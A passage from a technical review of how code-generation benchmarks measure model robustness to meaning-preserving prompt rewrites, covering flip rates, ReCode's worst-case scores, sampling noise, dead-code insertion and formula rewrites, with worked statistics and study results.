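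A search can also measure how much a task must change before a model fails. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, sort reworded versions of a task by their distance from the original, test the nearest first, and stop at the first failure. If a model passes at distances 0.02 and 0.05 and fails at 0.09, the task's last safe distance is 0.05 and its distance to failure is 0.09. The model's two scores are the averages of these distances over all tasks. Paul and colleagues tested four older models, including Codex and Llama 2, and found them less robust on complex tasks and on topics such as multi-threading.

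This method needs few calls to the model, but it is sensitive to chance. If a model fails 5% of the time on every version, including the original, the search will stop after 20 versions on average. The distance to failure then depends mostly on how close together the versions are.

### Counting losses and gains

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, once in the original form and once as a variant. It solves 80 of the originals. On the variants it fails 8 of those 80, but it solves 5 of the 20 tasks that it had failed before:

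| | Variant passes | Variant fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original passes** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Original fails** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Let *N* be the number of tasks, *B* the number of originals solved, *L* the number of tasks lost and *G* the number gained. The same results then give four different figures:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paired difference | (G − L) / N | −3 percentage points |
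| Relative drop | (L − G) / B | 3.75% |
| Flip rate | (L + G) / N | 13% |
| Conditional robustness | (B − L) / B | 90% |

The paired difference compares the result on each task with the result on its own variant. The relative drop is the net loss in passes as a share of the original passes. Conditional robustness is the share of originally passed tasks that the model still passes after the rewrite.

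The model now fails one in ten of the tasks it had solved, but its pass rate falls by only 3 points because newly solved tasks offset most of that loss. The paired difference is the right figure for predicting a model's total score on reworded tasks. Conditional robustness is more useful to someone who already has a working prompt and wants to know whether it is safe to tidy it up.

A model can even gain more correct answers than it loses when its input is rewritten. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026), models read hardware designs and wrote formal checks for 295 behaviors. When Aditi replaced the names in the designs with neutral ones such as `id_000`, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite went from 159 correct checks to 188, a rise of 9.8 percentage points. It gained 60 checks but lost 31 of the original 159, giving a flip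 rate of 30.8% and a conditional robustness of only 80.5%.

The balance between losses and gains also varies by benchmark. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports that changes to HumanEval prompts broke 2.5 tasks for every one they fixed. On LiveCodeBench, similar changes fixed about as many tasks as they broke, so the pass rate hardly moved. Some of these changes left out details of the task, so not every changed result came from an equivalent prompt.

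### ReCode's three scores

The scores that Wang and colleagues defined for ReCode allow for several variants of each task. Let *s* be the number of variants. If the model writes one program for each prompt, the scores are:

- **Robust pass** is the share of tasks for which the model solves all *s* variants.
- **Robust drop** is (pass@1 − robust pass) / pass@1.
- **Robust relative** is (L<sub>s</sub> + G<sub>s</sub>) / N. Here L<sub>s</sub> counts the tasks where the original passes and at least one variant fails, and G<sub>s</sub> counts those where the original fails and at least one variant passes.

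With one variant per task, the example above gives a robust pass of 77%, a robust drop of 3.75% and a robust relative of 13%. These are the same as the variant's pass rate, the relative drop and the flip rate. With several variants per task (*s* of them), robust pass and robust drop become worst-case scores, because the model loses a task if it fails any of the *s* variants. Robust relative combines the worst case for tasks the model first solved with the best case for tasks it first failed.

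If the model writes *n* programs for each prompt, Wang and colleagues group the first program for every variant, then the second for every variant, and so on. They count the number of groups, *rc*, in which all *s* programs pass, and put it into the pass@k formula in place of the number of correct programs:

robust pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − rc, k) / C(n, k)]

Robust relative applies the same formula to losses and gains separately, then adds the results. In a test with 100 programs per prompt and one variant per task, robust drop stayed about the same as *k* increased, while robust relative rose because a larger *k* gives each task more chances to flip between passing and failing.

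RD stands for "robust drop" in ReCode but "relative degradation" in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026). Relative degradation uses the same formula as robust drop, but with the ordinary pass rate on variants in place of the robust pass. The two values can differ greatly when each task has several variants.

### How worst-case scores grow

Suppose a model solves 95% of the original tasks and has an independent 0.95 chance of solving each variant. The rewrites do no harm at all, so the average drop is zero. But the chance of solving all *s* variants is 0.95 to the power *s*:

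| Variants per task | Average pass rate | Robust pass | Robust drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 37% |
| 30 | 95% | 21% | 77% |
| 50 | 95% | 8% | 92% |

Real failures are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. At the other extreme, a model might solve every variant of 95% of the tasks and no variant of the rest. Its average pass rate would also be 95%, but its robust pass would stay at 95% no matter how many variants each task had. So neither score can be calculated from the other without the results for each task.

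To score a whole category of rewrites in ReCode, Wang and colleagues require a model to solve every version under every rewrite in the category. For descriptions, that means ten kinds of rewrite with five versions each, or up to 50 variants. When they raised *s*, the number of versions per rewrite, from 1 to 10 for one model, CodeGen-16B-mono, the drops in its scores grew and then started to level off. They recommend five versions as a compromise, since the amount of computation rises in proportion to *s*.

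ReCode's robust drops, which often exceed 50%, are relative, worst-case drops over dozens of variants. The largest average drop that Mahmud and colleagues found was 6.7 percentage points. Because the two measures differ, these figures don't show that the coding agents of 2026 are many times more robust than the models of 2022, although they may be.

### Failures that would have happened anyway

Randomness in a model's output can produce many flips even when no program is rewritten. Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and someone runs it twice on the originals. On average, 16 tasks will pass then fail, and another 16 will fail then pass. The flip rate is 32% and conditional robustness is 80%, both worse than in the earlier example.

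The originals therefore need repeated runs too. The number of flips between two runs of the originals shows how many to expect by chance, and only flips beyond that number can be attributed to the rewrite.

Chance has an even larger effect on worst-case scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. They calculated pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If *c* of *m* runs succeed, a task's pass^k is C(c, k) / C(m, k). A task that an agent solves in 8 of 10 runs has a pass^5 of 56/252, or about 22%.

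One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, attempted the same tasks five times and had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the five attempts had been on five different variants, the robust drop would have been 55%. A stronger agent, built on Devstral-2, fell from 63.5% to 49.1%, which would be a robust drop of 23%.

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using greedy decoding, which should give the same output every time but may not in practice. Small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, can change which token is most probable. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent ten times with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, its score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. These differences probably affect agents more than models that write one short function, because an early difference can change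 the rest of a long run.

Greedy decoding also tests only one output per prompt, even if users normally run the model at a higher temperature. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses temperature 0 for its main results, then checks them at 0.8 with ten programs for each prompt, original or changed. It uses Fisher's exact test to estimate how likely the difference in passes would be if the change had no effect. Because the study runs many of these tests, it also applies a correction to limit the share of false positives among its findings.

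A failing variant found by a search needs to be run again before it is reported as a weakness, because the failure may be pure luck. With the model above, which has a pass rate of 0.95, a search through 30 harmless variants has a 79% chance of finding at least one that fails.

### Many variants or many runs of each

Agent runs are expensive. With a budget of *R* runs on rewritten versions of one task, a researcher could run the agent once on each of *R* variants, or use fewer variants and run the agent *K* times on each. Mahmud and colleagues show that using a new variant for every run is better for estimating the average pass rate, even though one run gives little information about any single variant.

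Each variant has its own chance *p* of being solved. Let s² be the variance of *p* between variants. A single run on one variant either passes or fails, which has a variance of p(1 − p). Let *v* be the average of this over all variants. The calculation then takes two steps:

1. Averaging *K* runs on one variant reduces the noise within it to v/K but doesn't affect the differences between variants. The variance of that variant's measured pass rate is therefore s² + v/K.
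2. There are R/K variants, and averaging over them divides the variance by R/K:

Var = (s² + v/K) / (R/K) = (K·s² + v) / R

The noise within variants contributes v/R however the researcher divides the runs. The differences between variants contribute K·s²/R, which is smallest when *K* is 1. The table shows the standard error, the square root of this variance, for R = 20, s² = 0.04 and v = 0.16:

| Runs per variant (K) | Number of variants | Standard error |
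|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.22 |

The last row corresponds to using one fixed rewrite with 20 runs. This measures that variant well but estimates the average over all variants poorly.

When each variant is run only once, a failure can't show whether the variant is reliably harder or the agent was unlucky. Mahmud and colleagues prove that s² + v equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average pass rate. With one run per variant, the results give this total but not s² or v separately. Their design is therefore good for measuring the average drop, but it can't show how much an agent's chance of passing varies between equivalent repositories.

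Runs on the original task also add noise. If the agent solves the original 80% of the time, the pass rate measured over 20 runs has a variance of 0.16/20, or 0.008. Adding the 0.01 from the variants gives a standard error of about 13 points for the drop on this task, and a 95% interval of about 26 points either way. This is consistent with Mahmud and colleagues' estimate that 20 runs on each side can detect only changes of about 25 points or more on a single task. Averaging over 28 such tasks would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points.

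### From these tasks to other tasks

Repeated runs reduce the noise from the model and the variants, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. Another set of 100 equally good tasks would have given a different result. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question.

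Comparing results task by task removes much of the data noise, since a hard task tends to be hard in both versions. For one run per task, the standard error of the paired difference is:

√(L + G − (G − L)²/N) / N

In the example with 8 losses and 5 gains, the standard error is 3.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 10 points to a gain of 4. The interval includes zero, so the example is not good evidence that the rewrite did any harm. If each of the 13 flips were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 would occur 58% of the time. Treating the two pass rates as if they came from separate sets of tasks would raise the standard error to 5.8 points.

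Sida Wang reports that an unpaired comparison of two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems can detect a difference in pass rate of about 11 percentage points. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The detectable difference might be even smaller when comparing original problems with their variants, because the same model attempts both.

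Results from the same program also tend to be correlated. Aditi's 295 behaviors came from only 40 hardware designs, so Aditi calculated intervals by resampling whole designs. The interval for the 9.8-point rise ran from a 2.5-point fall to a 21.6-point rise. Mahmud and colleagues' intervals cover only the noise from runs and variants on their 54 chosen tasks, so a statistically significant drop may not hold for other tasks.

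### What to state when reporting a drop

The baseline has to be the pass rate on the same task without the rewrite. ReCode's tests of rewritten code include half of a solution in each prompt, which makes the tasks easier. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 30.5% of the ordinary HumanEval prompts and 54.9% of those with half a solution. Its robust pass rate under layout changes was 35.4%, a large drop from the correct baseline of 54.9%. Comparing it with 30.5% would make it look like an improvement.

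Measuring the fall in percentage points or as a share of the original pass rate can change which model looks more robust. When Wang and colleagues reworded MBPP descriptions, InCoder-1B's pass rate fell from 12.8% to 1.1% and CodeGen-16B-mono's from 40.7% to 16.3%. InCoder had the larger relative drop (91% against 60%), but CodeGen lost more percentage points (24 against 12). A model with a low pass rate has few points to lose, so it helps to report the rates before and after the rewrite so that readers can calculate either figure.

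A report should also give the number of variants per task and specify whether the score is an average or a worst case. *Brittlebench* (2026), a framework for testing sensitivity to prompts, found that rewording can change how models rank, so models being compared should be tested on the same variants. Readers also need the decoding method and the number of runs on the original and rewritten tasks to judge how much of the drop could be due to chance. If the report includes an uncertainty interval, it should specify whether the interval accounts only for variation on the tasks tested or also for the choice of tasks.

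A full statement of the result in this section's example might read: "On 100 tasks, with one random variant each and one greedy run per prompt, pass@1 fell from 80% to 77%. Eight tasks changed from pass to fail, and five changed from fail to pass. The paired difference was −3 points, with a 95% interval from −10 to +4 that allows for the choice of tasks."

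## ReCode and later tests on single-function prompts

Wang and colleagues released ReCode in December 2022, and the later tests in this section reuse its rewrites, its scores or both. The study tested models with between 1 and 16 billion parameters from three open families, CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J. Newer models have long surpassed all of them. The study's scores are still useful for understanding what this kind of test measures, but not for judging a model released in 2026.

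### Four groups of rewrites

ReCode has 28 rewrites in four groups. Ten of the rewrites change the docstring. Some imitate typing errors by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, swapping two letters, misplacing spaces or capitalizing random letters. Others change word endings, add or substitute synonyms, change the tense, or translate the text into German and back. ReCode first collects the names of functions, variables and types from the prompt and the reference solution, and leaves those words unchanged. Otherwise, "Create a list a[][]" could become "Create a list [a][]".

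Six rewrites change the function's name. For example, `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong`, `finf_char_long` or `discover_char_long`.

The other two groups of rewrites change code, and an ordinary prompt has almost none. Wang and colleagues therefore add the first half of the reference solution to the prompt, and the model has to finish the function. If the solution has five lines, the prompt includes the first two. This resembles a programmer asking for help partway through a function.

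Three of the six syntax rewrites insert dead code, switch a loop between `for` and `while`, or swap the two sides of a comparison. The other three rename the most frequent variable to a name predicted by the language model CodeBERT, to `VAR_0`, or to a random string. The six format rewrites replace spaces with tabs, split the longest line, turn the docstring into comments, or add blank lines in one of three places.

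ReCode makes five versions of each random rewrite, because testing only one could easily miss a weakness. A random typing error, for example, might hit an unimportant word in one version and the key word in the next. Rewrites without randomness, such as switching to camel case, have only one version. Of the ten docstring rewrites, seven are random and three are not, so each description has 38 versions.

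The table shows the results for CodeGen-16B-mono, which had the highest pass rates in the study. "Robust" is the share of tasks where the model solved every version in the group.

| Group | Versions per task | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, robust | Relative drop | MBPP, original | MBPP, robust | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 38 | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58% | 40.7% | 16.3% | 60% |
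| Function name | 26 | 30.5% | 21.3% | 30% | 40.7% | 27.9% | 31% |
| Syntax | up to 26 | 54.9% | 15.9% | 71% | 57.1% | 3.8% | 93% |
| Format | 10 | 54.9% | 35.4% | 36% | 57.1% | 40.3% | 29% |

These are worst-case scores. A user who makes one typing error doesn't face a 58% loss.

Small changes to the prompt still caused some striking failures. One HumanEval task asks for the sum of a list after squaring some entries, cubing others and leaving the rest unchanged. The model completed this function correctly from the original prompt. When the tool added a blank line at the end of the prompt, the model left out the `else` branch that keeps the remaining entries, so the list 1, 2, 3 gives 1 instead of 6. Another task asks for the decimal part of a number. When the prompt contained typing errors such as "Retuxn the decimal pert of the number", the model wrote code that splits the number into its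 integer and decimal parts and adds them back together, so 3.5 gives 3.5 instead of 0.5.

### Whether syntax is really the weak point

Wang and colleagues conclude that code models are most sensitive to syntax changes. Differences in how many versions each group's score combines can't explain the ranking, because the docstring group has the most versions but a smaller drop than the syntax group. Function names also have more versions than format changes but a smaller drop on HumanEval.

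The results for single rewrites suggest a different problem. This table shows the relative drops for all six syntax rewrites and, from each of the other groups, the three rewrites that were most damaging on HumanEval. For the random rewrites, the model must still solve all five versions.

| Rewrite | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| **Syntax** | | |
| Dead code | 71% | 90% |
| Random variable name | 14% | 25% |
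| Variable renamed `VAR_0` | 10% | 10% |
| Swapped comparison | 7% | 5% |
| Variable name from CodeBERT | 6% | 10% |
| Switched loop | 2% | 7% |
| **Docstring** | | |
| Random capitals | 42% | 35% |
| Misplaced spaces | 42% | 29% |
| Neighbouring keys | 38% | 31% |
| **Function name** | | |
| Random capitals | 16% | 2% |
| Neighbouring keys | 10% | −1% |
| Camel case | 4% | 0% |
| **Format** | | |
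| Random blank lines | 17% | 18% |
| Docstring turned into comments | 17% | 7% |
| Split line | 4% | 3% |

On HumanEval, dead code alone lowers the robust pass to 15.9%, the same score as the whole syntax group. The two scores are equal for six of the nine models in the study. On MBPP, CodeGen-16B-mono scores 5.5% with dead code alone and 3.8% with the whole group.

The published figures don't include a score for the syntax group without dead code, but they limit how large its drop could be. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 90 of the 164 half-written HumanEval tasks. The robust pass and robust relative of each rewrite give the largest number of these 90 tasks that it could have made the model fail: 6 for switched loops, 7 for swapped comparisons, 7 for CodeBERT names, 10 for `VAR_0` and 16 for random names. Even if these failures never overlapped, they would add up to 46 tasks, a relative drop of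 51%, compared with 58% for docstrings. So for this model on HumanEval, the syntax group is the most damaging only because it includes dead code. The same calculation for MBPP gives a limit too loose to show whether this is also true there.

Combining versions does have a large effect in the other groups. On MBPP, no single change to the function name lowers CodeGen-16B-mono's score by more than 6%, but the group as a whole lowers it by 31%. Most of that drop comes from requiring the model to succeed with all 26 slightly different names.

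Wang and colleagues also ran a test with only one version of each rewrite, sampling 100 programs per prompt. CodeGen-16B-mono's relative drop was 55% for syntax, 53% for docstrings and 40% for function names. The drop for function names was 30% in the main test, which used five versions. It was probably larger here because this test used random sampling instead of greedy decoding, so some of the failures were due to chance.

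#### Why dead code does so much damage

The tool inserts dead code at a random place, and the worst place seems to be the end of the prompt, just before the model has to continue. Wang and colleagues give an example from a task that converts a number to another base. The prompt ends like this:

```python
    ret = ""
    while x > 0:
        for _i_3 in range(0):    # inserted, runs zero times
            return ret
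```

The model wrote the rest of the function correctly without the inserted loop, but with the loop it added an empty line and stopped. The resulting program never ends for any positive number, because nothing in the `while` loop changes `x`.

The inserted `return ret` copies the last line of the reference solution, from the half the model had to write. It makes the function look finished. A careful programmer would notice that it isn't, so this is a real mistake by the model. But nobody would write such a prompt by accident, and the mistake is weak evidence of how the model handles an ordinary change of syntax.

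Using five versions of a prompt makes it more likely that at least one will have dead code at the end. If a prompt has four places where dead code could go, including the end, the chance of it landing at the end is 25% for a single version and 76% for at least one of five.

Some dead-code prompts may also be impossible to complete, such as the one with a `break` outside any loop, and a model fails the task if even one version is impossible. The MBPP results would fit this explanation, since dead code reduced the scores of all nine models by 90% to 95%, even though their original scores ranged from 17.6% to 57.1%. However, a weakness shared by all nine models could also have produced these results without any broken prompts.

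#### How often a new name matters

CodeGen-16B-mono's failure on `removeLowercase` came from the camel-case rewrite of MBPP. That rewrite changed the model's result on 69 of the 974 tasks, or about 7%. The model failed 34 tasks it had previously passed and passed 35 it had previously failed, for a net gain of one. The `removeLowercase` failure is therefore one of many results that flipped after a small change to a name, but it doesn't show that camel case makes the model worse overall.

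### Larger models

Larger models did better on robust pass but worse on robust relative, which counts answers that change from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct. Between the 2-billion-parameter and 16-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen-mono, average robust pass rose from 17.4% to 21.7%, while robust relative rose from 27.9% to 35.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be overfitting, relying more on patterns peculiar to their training data.

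A simpler explanation is that a model can only start failing tasks that it originally solved. A model that fails every task both before and after the rewrite has a robust relative of zero, the best possible score. InCoder-1B often has one of the best scores for much the same reason. A better model also has more tasks that it can only just solve, and those results are the most likely to change.

The docstring results on HumanEval show how this works:

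| | CodeGen-2B-mono | CodeGen-16B-mono |
|---|---|---|
| Originals solved | 38 | 50 |
| Tasks with every version solved | 20 | 21 |
| Tasks counted as flips | 34 | 58 |

The larger model solved 12 more tasks than the smaller one in their original version, but only one more in every version. In at least 15 of its 58 flips, the larger model failed the original and solved a rewritten version.

On this test the larger model looks more fragile, with a relative drop of 58% compared with 47% for the smaller one. On function names the order is reversed, with 30% for the larger model and 39% for the smaller one. Averaged over the four groups and both benchmarks, the relative drops are 51% and 50%, so there is no clear sign that size made the model more or less robust.

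### Other languages and stronger tests

ReCode covers only Python and uses the benchmarks' own small test suites. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, extended it to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They applied ReCode's 28 kinds of rewrite to HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several languages, with five versions of each rewrite, or 140 rewritten prompts per problem. The four models they tested came from the InCoder and CodeGen families, so the models were no newer than those tested in ReCode.

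Some rewrites had to be adapted for Java and JavaScript. Functions in these languages usually have camel-case names, so the naming rewrite turns `getPositive` into `get_positive` rather than the reverse. Splitting a line is also easier than in Python, where the tool has to add a backslash to continue the statement.

One of their JavaScript examples resembles the failure on `removeLowercase`. Under the name `greatestCommonDivisor`, CodeGen-6B-multi wrote Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Under the misspelled name `grewtestCommonDivisor`, it wrote this:

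```javascript
let i = 0;
while (a>0) {
    a = a -b;
    i ++;
}
return b;
```

For 3 and 5, this returns 5 instead of 1. The prompt's description and examples still made the task clear, so the misspelling hadn't removed any information the model needed.

Rabbi and colleagues also translated the much larger set of tests from HumanEval+ into the three languages. The average number of tests per problem rose from 7.0 to 723 in C++, from 6.5 to 748 in Java, and from 8.0 to 710 in JavaScript. They manually corrected reference solutions that failed on unusual inputs and dropped tests that couldn't work in the new language, such as those with integers too large for its number types.

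A Java example shows what the extra tests catch. The task is to return the distinct numbers of a list in increasing order. CodeGen-6B-multi wrote a program that puts the numbers into a hash set, which removes duplicates but doesn't sort them. Java happens to list small positive numbers from such a set in increasing order, so the program passed the original tests. With negative numbers, it returned them in decreasing order (−1, −2, −3 and so on).

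Stronger tests lower the pass rate on both originals and variants, so they can make the relative drop larger or smaller. Suppose a model writes one wrong program for the original and a different wrong program for the variant. If only the first passes the weak tests, the results show a drop that the rewrite didn't cause. Both programs fail the stronger tests, so the drop disappears. But if the program for the original is correct and a wrong program for the variant passes the weak tests, the results miss a real drop that stronger tests will reveal.

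Rabbi and colleagues also used a more lenient score, which requires a model to solve only some of a task's five versions. This score is less sensitive to chance than robust pass because a single unlucky failure doesn't make the model fail the whole task.

### Layout changes and newer models

Most language models process text in chunks produced by a tokenizer, which may put a line break and the spaces after it into a single chunk. Adding a blank line can therefore replace a chunk that appeared millions of times in the model's training data with a rarer one, although a person would hardly notice the change.

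*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports results on ReCode's HumanEval variants for models with 7 billion parameters, again with five versions and greedy decoding. Format changes severely reduced the score of the model that used an ordinary tokenizer. Models that read raw bytes stayed stable or improved, as did models trained with the paper's own method, which uses compressed text during training. Of the four groups of changes, format showed the largest gap between reading tokens and reading bytes. So at least part of the format drop in ReCode is probably due to how the models received the text, rather than to a poor understanding of code.

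*TREAT* (2025), an evaluation framework, tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models did worse when the code in their prompts was rewritten without changing its behavior. Models that reason at length before answering, including these two, held up markedly better than models that answer directly. Misleading comments caused the largest drop, 20.0%.

A false comment gives the model wrong information, much as a misleading name does, so this drop differs from one caused by blank lines or renamed variables. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer the strongest models, and newer ones may show smaller drops.

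ReCode's scoring is also used for tasks other than writing Python. For example, *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) uses robust pass to test a system that translates C into Rust.

### Training on equivalent programs

Training on programs that look different but do the same thing may help models that depend too much on surface form. *SemRep*, from March 2026, tries this with QwQ-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model.

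The training has two stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes programs and gets a reward for good ones. In the first stage, the model rewrites a given program and gets a reward if the new version compiles and produces the same outputs on a set of tests. An exact copy earns no reward, but a copy with renamed variables or added comments does. In the second stage, the model follows an instruction to edit the code, and the reward also depends on tests for the requested change. A comparison model started from the same QwQ-32B and had the same total amount of training, all of it in the second stage.

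When given a task, SemRep's trained model also works in two steps. It first writes up to 16 equivalent versions of the code and uses the tests to choose one, then makes the requested edit to that version. In one example, a user wanted a series of calls to run in parallel. Editing the code directly produced a program that returned the answers in the wrong order. SemRep's model first moved each call into a helper function without changing what the program did, then made the helpers run in parallel while keeping the answers in order.

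To measure robustness, the study applied rewrites like ReCode's to docstrings, syntax and format in EditBench, a benchmark of real requests to edit code. The last column shows how many tasks kept the same result after the rewrite:

| Model | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, rewritten | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| QwQ-32B, trained on edits only | 53.7% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
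| GPT o4-mini | 57.4% | 53.7% | 83.3% |
| QwQ-32B with SemRep | 57.4% | 53.7% | 88.9% |

These are ordinary pass rates, so they aren't comparable with ReCode's worst-case scores. Every model lost about 3 to 4 percentage points, including the one trained on equivalent programs. The training didn't reduce the average loss, but fewer of that model's results changed. The paper gives the trained model's gain in robustness over the comparison model as 6.7%, but that figure matches its relative gain over o4-mini. Its consistency is 13.9 percentage points higher than the comparison model's.

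The percentages are consistent with a set of 108 tasks, so a loss of 3.7 points is only four tasks. Some results would have changed between two runs on the same prompt, and the table doesn't separate those changes from the ones the rewrites caused. Part of the improvement in consistency may come from using tests to choose among up to 16 versions, which lets the model discard a bad start.

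## Rewording the programming problem

ReCode's changes to descriptions were mostly typing errors and swapped words. People who ask for the same program can also phrase the whole request differently, put its sentences in another order, choose another function name or write a formula in another form:

| Rewrite | Before | After | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Insert a number between every two consecutive elements | Put a value between neighboring entries | Every requirement, including those for unusual inputs |
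| Reordering | Remove the duplicates, then return the first three items. For an empty list, return an empty list. | For an empty list, return an empty list. Otherwise, remove the duplicates, then return the first three items. | The order of the steps |
| Function name | `intersperse` | `place_between` | The description states the whole task, and the tests use the new name |
| Formula | `a*x + b = 0` | `a*x + a + b = a` | The values of `x` that solve it |

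In the reordering example, moving the sentence about empty lists preserves the problem's meaning, but swapping the two steps changes it. For the list 1, 1, 2, 3, removing duplicates and then taking the first three items gives 1, 2, 3, while taking the first three items and then removing duplicates gives 1, 2.

There is little evidence on how much reordering alone affects code generation. *Order Matters!* (2024), which is about finding bugs, cites earlier work in which shuffling the premises of a deduction lowered performance by over 30%.

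### Rewriting a formula

A formula has a syntax tree, so a tool can rewrite it as it would rewrite code, using the laws of algebra to preserve its meaning. Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026) used such rewrites in *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation* to test models that write C programs. One task was to find all numbers with `b` digits that are also the `b`-th power of a natural number `a`. When the prompt contained the formula `x = a^b`, GPT-4o's program computed `x` correctly. Given the equivalent `x + b = a^b + b`, GPT-4o wrote a program that set `x` to `a^b + b`, which is 18 instead of 16 for `a` = 4 and `b` = 2.

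They write a prompt as P(T, F), where T is the English text and F the formula. Under their basic definition, a model is *syntactically robust* if it writes equivalent programs for P(T, F₁) and P(T, F₂) whenever F₁ and F₂ are equivalent. Like the sine check, this definition can be met by always answering 0, and it treats one failure the same as a thousand. They therefore compare each program with a correct reference program and report a share:

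syntactic robustness degree = variants with a correct program / all variants tested

This is simply the pass rate on variants.

The study has 18 rewrite rules for equations and 12 for expressions without an equals sign. These are typical:

```text
E1 = E2   →   E1 + I = E2 + I
E1 = E2   →   E1 * I = E2 * I
E         →   E + I - I
E         →   E * I / I
```

`I` is a number or a coefficient such as `a`. The guard rules out the number 0, but a coefficient can also be 0. If `a` is 0, every `x` solves `a*x = a*3`, although only 3 solves `x = 3`. The multiplication rule is therefore safe only if the prompt says that the coefficient isn't 0, as one of the study's prompts does.

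Sarker and colleagues applied one to five rules in a row, which gave about 4,000 variants of 52 prompts. They ran each prompt five times and compared the resulting programs with the reference on 100 random inputs. The main comparison used 33 of the prompts and four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and CodeLlama. All four did worse as the number of rewrites grew. GPT-4o averaged 83.9%, or 87.4% when prompted to work step by step.

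The average on variants was 83.8% for prompts where the model could copy the formula into the program and 42.9% for prompts where it had to reason about the formula. For example, one prompt gives the force between two bodies as `9.8*a*b/d^2`. If the task is to compute the force, the model can copy the formula. If the task is to compute the work needed to move one body from distance `c` to distance `e`, the model has to integrate the formula to get `9.8*a*b*(1/c - 1/e)`. The gap makes sense because a program that copies a useless `+ 7 - 7` still works, but a model that has to solve or integrate the formula must deal with the extra terms.

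The two Llama models often wrote C++ or Python instead of C, and CodeLlama left out the code for reading the inputs about 600 times. These failures were unrelated to algebra.

The model o4-mini, the only one in the study trained to reason before answering, lost just 2 points or so on the reasoning prompts, even after five rewrites drawn from the most harmful rules. The large drops therefore seem to be a weakness of older models that answer directly.

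#### Simplifying the formula first

Sarker and colleagues also tried simplifying each formula before the model saw it. Their tool moves everything to the left of the equals sign, then cancels terms until nothing more cancels:

```text
a*x + a + b = a
a*x + a + b - a = 0      everything moved to the left
a*x + b = 0              + a and - a cancelled
```

Simplifying the formulas while leaving the English text unchanged raised the average on variants from 54.05% to 74.42%, close to the level on the original formulas. Removing the extra terms reversed most of the drop, which is good evidence that they caused the failures. But the simplifying rules largely reverse the rewriting rules, so the tool was solving a problem that the experiment had created. Formulas that people write may differ in ways that simple cancelling can't remove, such as a factored polynomial or a trigonometric identity.

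### Ten kinds of change to HumanEval

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, are a different team from ReCode's. They applied ten kinds of change to HumanEval prompts, which gave 12,834 variants, and had five small models write ten programs for each. The table shows pass@1 in percent for the seven changes that covered all or nearly all of the problems evenly:

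| Change | DeepSeek 6.7B | Llama 3.1 8B | CodeLlama 7B | CodeGen 7B | InCoder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 68.0 | 57.6 | 22.0 | 21.8 | 7.9 |
| Typos in function name | 67.2 | 57.4 | 19.1 | 19.6 | 6.3 |
| Typos in variable names | 68.9 | 58.5 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 7.0 |
| Typos in description | 65.4 | 57.5 | 18.9 | 18.7 | 7.1 |
| Synonyms in description | 65.2 | 57.6 | 17.7 | 18.3 | 6.3 |
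| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 60.1 | 54.1 | 19.0 | 19.3 | 6.3 |
| "Improved" description by GPT-4o | 60.2 | 54.5 | 41.7 | 19.2 | 6.9 |
| Examples removed | 56.3 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 7.2 |

GPT-4o was instructed to use the examples to make the improved descriptions more accurate. DeepSeek's score still fell by 7.8 points, about as much as with an ordinary paraphrase. CodeLlama's 41.7% is probably an error, since its score nearly doubled while every other model's fell.

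The other three changes replaced function names with synonyms, replaced variable names with synonyms, and added extra examples. These produced fewer variants because some names had no synonyms and some problems had too few tests to supply examples. Their averages aren't directly comparable with the original score because they give some problems more weight than others. Llama 3.1 scored only 50.4% with extra examples, but that may partly reflect which problems had the most variants.

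The study also measures the absolute difference between each variant's pass rate and the original's, which averaged 12.8 points for DeepSeek and 2.8 for InCoder. Much of this could be chance, because there were only ten programs per prompt. If each program a model writes has a 50% chance of solving the task, the pass rates of two sets of ten programs for the same prompt will differ by about 18 points on average.

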